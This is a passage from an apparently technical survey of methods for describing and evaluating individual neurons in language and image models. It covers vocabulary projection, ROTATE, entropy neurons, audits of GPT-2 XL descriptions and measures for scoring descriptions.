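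Separate methods for language models used parts of this idea, some of them earlier. In 2023, GPT-4 proposed counterexamples for GPT-2 XL, which were experiments of this kind, although the revision that followed was a small addition to the pipeline. SASC, from the same year, also tests descriptions on newly written sentences, but only to choose among five finished descriptions. NeuronScope revises its descriptions repeatedly, but based on scores for excerpts already in the corpus rather than tests on new sentences.

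The closest counterpart to MAIA for language models is the agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026). It keeps several competing hypotheses about a unit. For each one, it writes 12 texts that should activate the unit and 12 matched controls that should not, runs them through the model and computes seven measures, including how well the hypothesis separates the two groups. It then revises the hypothesis based on the weakest measures and repeats the process, typically for five rounds.

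The matched controls serve the same purpose as image editing in MAIA and the edited sentences in the football example. Text is in one way easier to edit than a picture, because the agent can change one word and be certain that the others are the same. But changing a single word can alter the topic, the grammar and the likely next token together, and separating these effects takes further controls. Even one round testing a single hypothesis for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B would require 11 million new texts, so agents of this kind suit a short list of neurons that someone already has a reason to examine. The agent can also change a unit's activation to see how the model's output changes, but by default the result doesn't affect which description is chosen.

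## Reading what a neuron writes to the output

Exemplars and experiments on the input show what makes a neuron activate, but not how the activation changes the model's output. The exemplars of the football neuron would be the same whether it made the model more likely to write "goal", made the model less likely to repeat "penalty", or had no effect on the next word. That information is in the neuron's output weights, and a researcher can read some of it without running any text through the model.

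### The key-value account

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), by Geva, Schuster and colleagues, compares the feed-forward block to a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. A neuron's input weights are its key, its output weights are its value, and its activation measures how well the residual stream matches the key. Earlier designs for such memories rescaled the activations to sum to one. The feed-forward block doesn't, so many neurons can be strongly active at once without weakening one another. (Usage varies: *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses "keys" for the activations themselves.)

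The 2020 paper also conjectures that each key captures a pattern in the text and that its value represents the tokens likely to come next. When a neuron works this way, a good description of what activates it nearly determines what it promotes. Some neurons work differently, including many token detectors in OPT that suppress the word that activates them.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) extended this account by treating the vector at each position as a probability distribution over the vocabulary, which every layer revises. Each neuron contributes a small part of the revision, and many neurons promote tokens that share a recognisable theme. The researchers used this finding to control GPT-2's output, reducing the toxicity of its text by almost 50%.

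### Vocabulary projection

The calculation behind these themes follows from how the model scores tokens. Let $x$ be the residual stream after the last layer and $u_t$ the output matrix's vector for token $t$. Leaving out the final normalisation, the score of token $t$ is $u_t \cdot x$. The stream is a sum of everything that the layers have added to it, including $a_j w_{\mathrm{out},j}$ from neuron $j$. With $x_{\text{rest}}$ for everything else in the sum, the score is

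$$u_t \cdot x = u_t \cdot x_{\text{rest}} + a_j\,(u_t \cdot w_{\mathrm{out},j})$$

The last term is the neuron's direct contribution. The neuron's activation $a_j$ depends on the text, but $u_t \cdot w_{\mathrm{out},j}$ does not. Computing this dot product for every token gives the neuron's vocabulary projection, $z_j = U w_{\mathrm{out},j}$, where the rows of $U$ are the token vectors. When the activation is positive, the neuron promotes the tokens with the highest values and suppresses those with the lowest.

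Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has three tokens. The neuron's output weights are (0.5, 0.5) and its activation is 2, so it adds (1, 1) to the stream, changing it from (0, 1) to (1, 2).

| Token | Token vector | Projection | Score without neuron | Score with neuron | Probability without | Probability with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal | (2, 1) | 1.5 | 1 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
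| match | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| violin | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −3 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

The score of "match" rises by 1, but its probability falls because the score of "goal" rises by more. A positive projection therefore doesn't guarantee that a token becomes more likely. Both ends of the list matter for gated neurons, because their activations can be negative. With an activation of −2, the neuron would raise the score of "violin" by 2 and lower that of "goal" by 3.

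The final normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its size, which scales every neuron's contribution by the same factor. It also multiplies each dimension by a learned weight. Some researchers apply the normalisation to the output weights before projecting them and others don't, so they can get different token lists for the same neuron. Researchers also use the projection to find the neurons that contribute to particular words in image captions.

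The derivation covers only the neuron's direct effect on the output. Later layers also read what the neuron writes, and may promote different tokens as a result. This indirect effect is absent in the last layer, but a neuron in the second layer of a 32-layer model has 30 layers after it. Early neurons may mostly write information for later layers to use, in directions that the output matrix wasn't trained to read. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) found that projection predicted a unit's effect on the output gradually better from early layers to later ones.

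Another difficulty is that a ranking of tokens always has a top 50, even if the weights are random. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) therefore keep only outliers, which in GPT-2 are tokens whose score is more than 4 standard deviations from the average. If the scores followed a bell curve, only a few of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would pass this threshold by chance. Their method describes the features of transcoders, which are sparse replacements for feed-forward blocks, but neurons have the same problem. They can check a token that supposedly activates a feature by running it through the model, but they have no such check for the tokens the feature supposedly promotes, so they treat those as an optional part of the description.

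### Comparing descriptions of the input and the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues give an example of how the two kinds of description can complement each other. One feature activates on text about competition in business and society, and its projection consists of forms of the word "war". It takes both descriptions to suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "bidding war", "trade war" and "culture war".

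To compare such descriptions systematically, they had GPT-4o mini describe each unit from three kinds of evidence:

- the five sentences that activate it most
- the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in its vocabulary projection
- the tokens whose scores change most when they amplify the unit, meaning that they fix its activation at a high value while the model reads 32 short random texts.

Amplification takes later layers into account, which projection can't do.

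Each description then had to pass two tests. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. Each sentence's score was the unit's highest activation on any token, and the description passed if the first five sentences had a higher average score. In the output test, the model containing the unit continued openings such as "I think" while the researchers held the unit's activation at four values, two positive and two negative. They did the same for two randomly chosen units. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

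The study included 2,560 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 80 from each layer. The percentages of descriptions that passed, each with a margin of error of less than 2 points, were:

| Evidence for the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplars | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| Exemplars, Transluce's best-of-many descriptions | 89.8 | 39.0 |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| Amplification | 74.0 | 43.8 |
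| All three, with the evidence pooled in one prompt | 86.2 | 41.8 |
| All three, with the descriptions joined together | 84.9 | 44.6 |

Descriptions from exemplars did only slightly better than guessing on the output test, so they are a poor guide to what a neuron will do if someone amplifies it. Projection did better, but still scored only 45.8%. One reason may be that a single neuron changes the text too little for a judge to notice. Every method scored between 64% and 75% on features that sparse autoencoders had found in the residual stream of the same model family. The setup probably also favours projection. Half of the texts come from negative activations, and the projection prompt includes both ends of the token list, while the exemplars cover only the highest activations.

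A gated neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so one group of sentences nearly always has a higher average activation than the other. Even an unrelated description would therefore pass the input test about half the time. Compared with that 50% baseline, projection's score of 71.2% shows a real but modest link between what a neuron promotes and what activates it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that combining the sources works best, which was true of their sparse autoencoder features but not of neurons. For features in the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, pooling all three kinds of evidence raised the input score from 56.6%, the best for any single source, to 66.6%, and the output score from 56.5% to 64.9%. For neurons, no combination beat the best single source on either test. The joined descriptions are still a good compromise, scoring about 5 points below the best on the input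 test and about 1 point below on the output test.

The same study also compared the descriptions from exemplars and from projection by hand, for 100 features where both had passed the two tests. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23% projection gave a more general version of the same concept. For the other 13% they had no clear relation. These were all sparse autoencoder features, and the proportions may differ for neurons.

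Methods based on output weights also take much less computation because they don't search a corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that, for all the feed-forward features of Gemma-2 2B, finding exemplars in even a small set of 25,000 short excerpts takes about 140 times as much computation as projection and about 390 times as much as amplification.

Promoted tokens can also help activate units that appear dead. For 1,850 dead features in Gemma-2 2B, researchers built prompts from the tokens and descriptions produced by projection and amplification. Among the residual-stream features, 62% activated on at least one prompt, compared with 9% of the feed-forward features. A single ordinary token was enough in most of these cases. With 1,600 prompts per feature, some successes may be due to luck, but the result confirms that a unit can seem dead only because the query set lacks the right text.

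### Separating one neuron's weights into parts

A polysemantic neuron is hard to interpret from its projection because the top of the list mixes tokens from several themes. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that splits a weight vector into several vectors, called vocabulary channels, each with a clearer theme.

ROTATE looks for vectors whose projection has high kurtosis, a measure of how much a few extreme values dominate. For a projection with scores $z_t$, average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

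$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \operatorname{mean}_t\left[\left(\frac{z_t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

A bell curve has a kurtosis of zero. If one token out of 100 scores 10 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is about 95. If half the tokens score 1 and the other half score −1, the kurtosis is −2. Avrahamy and colleagues checked this measure on neurons that earlier research had linked to single concepts. The median neuron in this group had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

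For a weight vector $w$, ROTATE works as follows:

1. Draw a random vector $h$ and use it to define a reflection, $R = I - 2hh^\top/\lVert h\rVert^2$.
2. Apply the reflection to the weights, $v = wR$. This changes their direction but not their length.
3. Adjust $h$ by gradient descent to minimise $-\lambda \log(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(vU)) + 1 - \cos(v, w)$, where $U$ is the output matrix with one column per token.
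4. Save $v$ as a channel, and exclude the tokens with the most extreme scores from later kurtosis calculations.
5. Repeat from step 1 with a new $h$, 50 times in total.

The procedure needs only the weights and no text. A reflection can turn $w$ into any other vector of the same length, so only the cosine term in step 3 ties a channel to the neuron. Without the exclusions in step 4, nearly every run found the same channel again. Different random starts gave similar sets of channels, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 between matched pairs.

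In Gemma-2-2B-it, for example, neuron 9005 in layer 18 has a positive activation on formal text about plus and minus signs and a negative activation on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". One channel of its gate weights contains forms of "negative", and another contains forms of "until". One of its output channels promotes "negative" and "positive" when the activation is positive, while others promote "until", "wait" and "wasn't" when it is negative.

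It is less clear that every channel reflects what its neuron does. In a sample of 20 neurons, the top token of a channel had a median rank of 122,302 out of 256,000 in the neuron's own projection, close to that expected for a random token. Avrahamy and colleagues interpret this as evidence that ROTATE finds tokens that ordinary projection misses. It could also mean that many channels contain tokens that the neuron has little effect on, so the evidence for these channels has to come from tests of the neuron's behaviour.

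In one such test, a language model wrote 40 sentences that fitted a channel's description and 40 that didn't. The matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more for 71% of channels in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 58% in layer 22. With random descriptions, the figures were 25% and 20%. In layers 4 and 8, ROTATE's figure was about 50%, so the method also works less well in early layers.

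They also removed single channels from the gate weights. The neuron's activation fell towards zero on inputs matched to the removed channel and barely changed on others. Part of this selectivity follows from the setup, because they matched each input to the channel that gave the largest product with it, and removing that channel subtracts a multiple of that product.

### ROTATE compared with exemplars

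To describe a whole neuron, a language model first describes 25 channels of the gate weights and 25 of the input weights, then condenses these into one description for positive activations and one for negative. These descriptions don't use the output weights, so the comparison is about what activates the neuron. Finding the channels requires no text, but the prompt for describing each one includes up to five examples from The Pile, which also affects what the comparison can show.

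Avrahamy and colleagues compared two sets of descriptions for 150 neurons from layers 12, 18 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One set came from Transluce. The other was new and based on 20 exemplars plus the projections of the neuron's gate and input weights. A judge model received an excerpt that activated the neuron, along with both descriptions, and chose the one that explained the activation better. It made each choice twice with the order of the descriptions swapped, and if the two choices differed, the result counted as a tie.

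| Excerpts | Against Transluce's descriptions | Against exemplars plus projection |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile, 100 strongest activations | ROTATE usually ahead | Nearly tied |
| The Pile, ranks 100 to 500 | ROTATE won 63% to 69%, its largest margins | ROTATE clearly ahead |
| FineWeb, 100 strongest activations | ROTATE usually ahead | ROTATE clearly ahead |

Descriptions based on exemplars did relatively worse on weaker activations, as expected, since they are based only on the strongest ones. Even these weaker activations are far from typical, since the 500 strongest in a sample of 2 million tokens would be the top 0.025%.

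These comparisons also depend on the corpus. Transluce took its exemplars from chat transcripts and FineWeb, not The Pile, which may account for part of ROTATE's lead on The Pile. FineWeb is the fairer test against Transluce, and ROTATE mostly won there too. The other competitor's exemplars came from The Pile, and it did worse against ROTATE on FineWeb than on the strongest activations from The Pile. This fits the evidence from BERT that patterns in one corpus may not hold in another.

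A more serious problem is that the judge was instructed that a description should win if any one of its themes explained the excerpt, and not to penalise additional themes. This favours ROTATE, whose descriptions are often long lists. For one neuron, ROTATE's description mentions sleep, dreaming, restarting, bursting, central locations, hanging and code that filters arrays. The competing description mentions sleep, snoring, waking up and common function words. On an excerpt of C++ code for looking up a host name, the judge preferred ROTATE's description, presumably because it mentioned code. Human annotators mostly agreed with the judge, but they followed the same instructions.

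The opposite happened for an excerpt about prose poems, where Transluce's "references to poetic forms, styles, or innovation" beat a ROTATE description that listed code, suffixes, Slavic fragments and coupons. The comparison therefore supports the claim that ROTATE covers more of what activates a neuron. It does not test whether the neuron stays inactive on text that fits the other themes in the list, which a person using the description would also need to know.

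### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Projection and ROTATE assume that a neuron's function is to promote or suppress particular tokens. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), by Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, studies neurons that instead affect how evenly the model spreads its probability over tokens. One kind, the entropy neuron, does this largely through the final normalisation.

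The toy vocabulary can illustrate this with a third stream dimension, in which all three token vectors are zero, and a normalisation that divides the stream by its length. A stream of (3, 4, 0) has length 5, so the scores are 10/5, 3/5 and −7/5. If a neuron adds (0, 0, 12), the stream becomes (3, 4, 12), which has length 13, and the scores shrink to 10/13, 3/13 and −7/13.

| Token | Neuron's projection | Probability without neuron | Probability with neuron |
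|---|---|---|---|
| goal | 0 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| match | 0 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| violin | 0 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The order of the tokens hasn't changed, but the model's prediction has become much less certain. The projection is zero for every token, so by that measure the neuron has no effect. In a real model, the projection would contain small values instead of exact zeros, and a list of the top 50 tokens would look like noise. An explainer model asked to find a theme in that list might well invent one.

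For example, neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small raises the entropy of the output and brings the output closer to the overall frequencies of tokens in text. This is a sensible fallback because a model with no information about the next token does best by predicting each token at its overall frequency. More generally, Stolfo and colleagues found that the less confident the model is, the closer its output tends to be to those frequencies.

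They also identified token frequency neurons, which act along the output direction that corresponds to token frequency. Unlike entropy neurons, these change the scores of many tokens directly. A projection would show common tokens at one end and rare ones at the other, with no shared meaning among them.

Amplifying an entropy neuron changes the model's confidence, but a researcher could not tell this from a list of the tokens whose scores changed most. The researcher can detect it by ablating the neuron twice, once normally and once with the normalisation's divisor fixed at its original value. If most of the effect disappears when the divisor is fixed, the neuron acts by changing the size of the residual stream.

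## Testing whether a description is true

A description such as "days of the week" implies that the neuron activates on every mention of a day of the week and on nothing else. Readers often also assume that the model uses the neuron when it processes those mentions. Each of these three claims can be true without the others. If the neuron activates only on "Monday" and "Tuesday", the description is too broad. If it activates on every day of the week and also on the names of months, the description is too narrow. A neuron that activates on every day of the week and nothing else may have no influence on how the model completes "The day after Monday is".

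### An audit of the best descriptions of GPT-2 XL

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues tested all three claims on OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. For the two claims about input, they randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that seemed most likely to pass, those with a simulation score of at least 0.8.

To test a description, they first had to decide which strings it covers. "Years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003 themselves, and it arguably includes phrases such as "the year before 2002". Huang and colleagues took "between" to include both ends and approximated each description's meaning with a finite list of strings. They then built two sets of sentences for each neuron:

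- To find out whether the described text activates the neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and wrote a sentence around each. A word that leaves the neuron inactive is a Type I error.
- To find out whether anything else activates it, they searched a large corpus for strings that do, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fits the description. A string that doesn't fit is a Type II error.

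They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones. They used a program instead of GPT-3.5 for descriptions about spelling, because the model has no direct access to the letters in a token.

Let $E$ be the test strings that fit the description and $A$ the test strings on which the neuron's activation is above zero. The two measures are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|A|}$$

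Precision is the share of strings matching the description that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating strings that match the description. Here, the description is used to predict the neuron's activation. In sparse probing, the neuron is used to predict the label, so precision and recall swap, but the F1 score stays the same.

On average, over a third of the strings that fit a description did not activate its neuron (precision 0.64), and half of the strings that activated the neuron did not fit its description (recall 0.50). The average F1 score was 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so the real ones still carried information.

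Among these 300 neurons, the F1 score correlated at −0.1 with the simulation score, so a higher simulation score did not indicate a more accurate description. But all 300 had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation within such a narrow band is weak evidence about whether the score can separate poor descriptions from good ones across its full range.

The audit also uses a stricter standard than OpenAI's claim. Bills and colleagues said that a description scoring above 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activations. The audit counts every activation above zero, so a description that fits only the strong ones has lower recall, though this would not explain the low precision.

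The neuron described as "days of the week" also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and did not activate on weekdays unless "on" came before them. It seems to respond to a phrase structure that weekdays often appear in. Another neuron's description was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When Huang and colleagues replaced each adjective with its opposite, so that a "negligible" impact became a "drastic" one, the neuron's activations hardly changed. Among 100 descriptions with Type II errors, they found at least six that confused opposites in this way. Most of the other errors involved strings that were unrelated to the description but had something in common with each other, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons.

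They also tested whether several neurons with similar descriptions would do better together, using a linear probe on their activations. With 16 such neurons, the F1 score rose to 0.73, but 16 random neurons from the same layer scored 0.69, so the descriptions helped little in choosing which neurons to combine. Both scores may also be less impressive than they look, because a probe that always answers "yes" would score 0.67 if half the test strings fit the description.

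Some descriptions are too vague to test properly. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean toppings, Italian food or both. Others are worded like "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark counts. Huang and colleagues suggest writing descriptions in a formal language, such as a programming language. Foote and colleagues' graphs come closer to this, although a list of tokens and contexts is harder to read than a phrase.

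### How a half-wrong description can score perfectly

An example from the same audit helps explain the low precision. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", where the description is right, and only an excerpt containing "2001" could reveal the mistake.

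If a share $n$ of the corpus's excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

$$1 - (1-n)^5 \approx 5n$$

With $n$ at 0.1%, this is about 0.5%. A simulator that applied the description without error would therefore give it a perfect score about 99.5% of the time. The real figure would be a little lower, because texts that mention 2000 are more likely than other texts to mention 2001. Adding random excerpts lowers that figure slowly, since even 500 of them would include "2001" only 39% of the time.

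Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by taking test strings from the description. Half of these would be "2001", so the precision would be 0.50. The recall would be 1, because the description covers everything that activates the neuron, and the F1 score would be 0.67. The real descriptions had a lower average F1 score than this deliberately half-wrong one.

### Swapping activations between prompts

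Neither sentence set can show whether the model uses the neuron. For that, Huang and colleagues swapped activations between two runs of the model:

1. Choose a prompt whose correct answer depends on the concept, such as "The year after 2023 is", and check that the model answers correctly.
2. Run the same prompt with another year, such as 2000, and record the neuron's activation.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
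4. Check whether the answer changes from 2024 to 2001. If it does, the neuron carries the information about the year that the model uses here.

They applied this to groups of neurons with descriptions about six concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which covered 27% of the descriptions. Each concept had two tasks. For locations, the model had to name a country's capital in one and the city where a landmark is located in the other. Within a layer or block of layers, they ranked neurons by how confidently the descriptions linked them to the concept, and swapped between 1% and 100% of them. For comparison, they also swapped neurons chosen at random and neurons chosen by how selectively they activated on the relevant words.

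Choosing neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as choosing at random, except for numbers, where it worked better than chance but still far worse than choosing by activation. Swapping every neuron in the first layer had a strong effect, and the 20% of neurons that activated most selectively on the relevant words accounted for 80% of that effect. But 20% of a GPT-2 XL layer is 1,280 neurons, and swapping a single neuron didn't change the answer in any task tested.

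The swap test is stricter than most descriptions warrant, because both prompts in a pair contained an instance of the concept, such as two different years. A neuron that activated equally on every year would fit the description "years" and might help the model recognise that a year is present, but swapping its activation between 2000 and 2023 would change nothing. Replacing the year with an unrelated word would be a better test of such a neuron. The result is most relevant to model editing, because using these descriptions to choose which weights to change would work about as well as choosing at random. Descriptions of neurons in newer models may have the same weakness, since those based on exemplars did poorly in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test.

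### Detection, fuzzing and intervention scoring

The audit required thousands of new sentences for 300 neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, needed tests that were practical to run on millions of units. Their units were sparse autoencoder features, each active in less than 0.01% of contexts. For units this sparse, predicting whether a unit activates matters more than predicting how strongly, so they treated each description as a yes-or-no classifier.

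In detection, a language model receives the description and a whole excerpt, and predicts whether the excerpt activates the unit. In fuzzing, the excerpt has some tokens marked, and the model predicts whether those tokens activate the unit. Both take less computation than simulation, which requires a prediction for every token.

Each test can miss a flaw in a description. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that activates on "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. The description "code written in Go" would do well on detection, although it omits the word that the neuron activates on. The description "the word 'return'" would do well on fuzzing, because the correct marks are all on that word, but worse on detection if the excerpts included other languages that use "return". Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests, because a description that scores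 high on fuzzing but lower on detection probably identifies the right tokens but not the right contexts.

The choice of inactive excerpts matters as much here as it does for simulation. If they are a random sample of the corpus, almost none will contain "2001", so a description that wrongly includes that year will pass both tests. Including excerpts that fit the description but don't activate the unit would fix this, but finding them requires a search.

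Paulo and colleagues also tried two scores that don't rely on yes-or-no answers. One measures whether the description helps a language model predict the text of activating excerpts. The other, the fastest of their methods, compares vectors for the description and the excerpt.

For the effect on the output, they introduced intervention scoring. The subject model writes a continuation of a prompt twice, once normally and once with the unit's activation altered. A scoring model then estimates how probable the description $z$ is, given each text:

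$$S = \operatorname{mean}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{altered text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

If a description has a probability of 0.02 after the altered text and 0.005 after the normal text, that pair contributes log 4, or about 1.39, to the intervention score. Intervention scoring can give a high score to a description of a feature's effect on the output, even when it is hard to describe which inputs activate the feature. For example, one feature made the model write words about reputation, but its detection score was only 0.6 because no simple property of the input explained when it activated.

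A strong enough intervention can make any unit look interpretable, because it can make the model always produce the same words, which are easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions only at equal strength, measured by how far they shift the model's predictions. The score also doesn't measure what activates the unit, and a unit could score well even if the model rarely uses it at that strength.

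All of these tests must be adjusted for neurons. For a gated neuron, a researcher has to choose a threshold for "active" and decide how to handle strong negative values. Treating a neuron as simply on or off also discards more information than treating a feature that is almost always off in the same way.

### Measures that miss a bad description

Studies that compare descriptions with activations use different measures to score the match. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) collects 18 such measures and uses two sanity checks to test whether each can detect a description that is too narrow or too broad. The missing labels test takes the best label for a neuron and removes it from a random half of the inputs that have it. The extra labels test adds the label to random inputs until about twice as many have it. Either change should lower the score.

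Suppose a neuron activates on 4 of 10,000 inputs. The exact description covers those four, a narrow one covers two of them, and a broad one covers all four and four others. Treating the neuron as simply on or off, the scores are:

| Measure | Exact | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9998 | 0.9996 |
| AUC, as used for PRISM | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.75 |
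| Intersection over union | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy barely changes because, for almost every input, the neuron is inactive and the label is absent. Recall is computed only on the inputs that activate the neuron, so an overly broad description doesn't lower it. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that asking people whether a phrase fits a neuron's exemplars measures only recall. Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect collected human ratings this way, so raters would have accepted "animals" as a description of a neuron that responds only to dogs.

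The checks used simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly and real units from image and language models. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the neurons in every test. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Most failures involved neurons that rarely activate. When a neuron activated on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall could detect extra labels.

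Correlation passes the test only when the inputs are a random sample. When half the inputs came from the top 0.2% of activations, as in "top-and-random" scoring, correlation detected extra labels for only 60% of real neurons, compared with 99.9% under random sampling. This is the "2001" problem measured across many neurons, and Oikarinen and colleagues use it to explain why descriptions with very high simulation scores did so badly in Huang and colleagues' audit.

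Tests on generated inputs have the opposite bias. If a neuron responds to all cats and its description is "black cats", every generated picture or sentence about a black cat will activate it, and other cats will rarely appear among the controls. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that such tests can't reliably penalise descriptions that are too narrow. The same weakness affects SASC's choice among candidate descriptions, PRISM's AUC and the activation rate that Ji and colleagues used for image neurons. A researcher could check for both kinds of mistake by combining a test on generated inputs with a sample of inputs that activate the neuron, as Huang and colleagues did.

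A second experiment used neurons with known functions, such as those in a classifier's final layer, to test whether each measure scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is near 0, correlation did best with 0.88 and cosine similarity came second with 0.87. Recall scored 0.67 and top-and-random correlation 0.66. Cosine similarity is less dependable than its score suggests because it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

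Passing the checks is a minimum requirement. Intersection over union passes both checks, but it can still be high for a label that is true of most inputs, as it was for one of Mu and Andreas's formulas. Correlation is better here, because a label that is true of nearly every input has little variation to correlate with the neuron's activity.

### Human ratings across the whole activation range

Correlation over a random sample is a sound measure but expensive when people supply the labels, because someone has to decide for every image whether the described concept is present. With 50,000 images and three raters, testing one description of one neuron costs about $600 at Amazon Mechanical Turk's prices. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) introduces two techniques that together reduce the cost about 40-fold.

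The first is importance sampling. Most concepts are rare, so a small random sample may contain no examples at all. The method chooses images with a probability proportional to

$$|\bar a_i \cdot \bar c_i|$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$ and $\bar c_i$ is an estimate of whether the concept is present, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimate comes from SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP. A fifth of the sampling probability is spread evenly over all images, in case SigLIP is wrong. The calculation then corrects for the uneven sampling by giving an image that was 20 times more likely to be chosen a twentieth of the weight. This reduces the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, without favouring the neuron's strongest activations in the final estimate.

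The second technique accounts for raters' mistakes, which affected about 23% of their answers. Suppose a concept is present in 5% of images, and two of three raters say they see it in a particular image. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is present is only 15%, even though a majority vote would count it as present. This is because 95% of images lack the concept, and two of three raters wrongly reporting it is fairly common. If all three say they see it, the probability is 66%. The study used these probabilities instead of votes, and replaced the fixed 5% with SigLIP's estimate for each image.

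The researchers applied both techniques to 100 neurons from a late layer of each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Three raters judged 180 images for each description. With five description methods, this made 1,000 pairs of neurons and descriptions, at a total cost of $2,160. Averaged over the two networks, the correlations were:

| Method | How it chooses a description | Correlation |
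|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits concepts to activations over the whole range | 0.21 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches words to images, with more weight on strong activations | 0.15 |
| INVERT | Picks the class label that best separates high from low activations | 0.13 |
| MAIA | Lets a language model run experiments | 0.11 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Has a language model summarise captions of exemplars | 0.10 |

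Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat, but this comparison limited it to one concept per neuron. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect did poorly because they focus on exemplars, which makes their descriptions too specific, and because the quality of their descriptions varies widely between neurons.

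Linear Explanations' lead is less certain than it looks in the table. The version in the study learns its descriptions from SigLIP's outputs, and SigLIP also influenced the final labels. When the researchers gave every image the same 5% starting probability, so that only the raters determined the labels, Linear Explanations still had the highest average in both networks, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant in either. The researchers had also helped develop three of the five methods, though one of these, Describe-and-Dissect, finished last. The low correlations are a more reliable finding, although rater errors probably lower them somewhat.

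The ranking probably does not carry over to language models. CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations depend on a model that can match images to words, and the neurons came from late layers of classifiers trained on ImageNet, whose labels include many of the relevant concepts. But some of the reasoning should carry over. Descriptions based on exemplars have the same blind spot in text, as the comparison with ROTATE suggested. The sampling method could also work for text, with a small language model providing the rough estimates. Raters would find the task harder because they would be judging individual tokens, sometimes based on text several paragraphs earlier.

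### Functions with a known description

When a description fails on a real neuron, it is often unclear whether the explainer made a mistake or the neuron has no simple description. FIND, a 2023 benchmark by Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues, removes this ambiguity by testing explainers on functions the researchers wrote themselves. Some functions take numbers, others transform strings, and others imitate neurons by responding to words related to a hidden concept. The explainer can try any input and see the output, and the researchers compare its description with the true one.

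Many of the functions include a complication, such as noise or different behaviour on part of the range. Suppose a function returns $3x + 2$ except between 10 and 12, where it returns 0. An explainer that tries −100, 0, 5 and 50 will describe the general rule correctly but miss the exception. The language-model agents in the study could form hypotheses and run experiments, but they tended to fail in the same way, capturing a function's overall behaviour and missing local details. With a real neuron, such an agent would overlook the difference between "2000" and "2000 and 2001".

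FIND tests whether an explainer can find a pattern that is known to exist. It can't show how often real neurons have such patterns, so a good result is better evidence for the explainer's method than for any particular description it produces.

### Descriptions as hypotheses, and newer explainers

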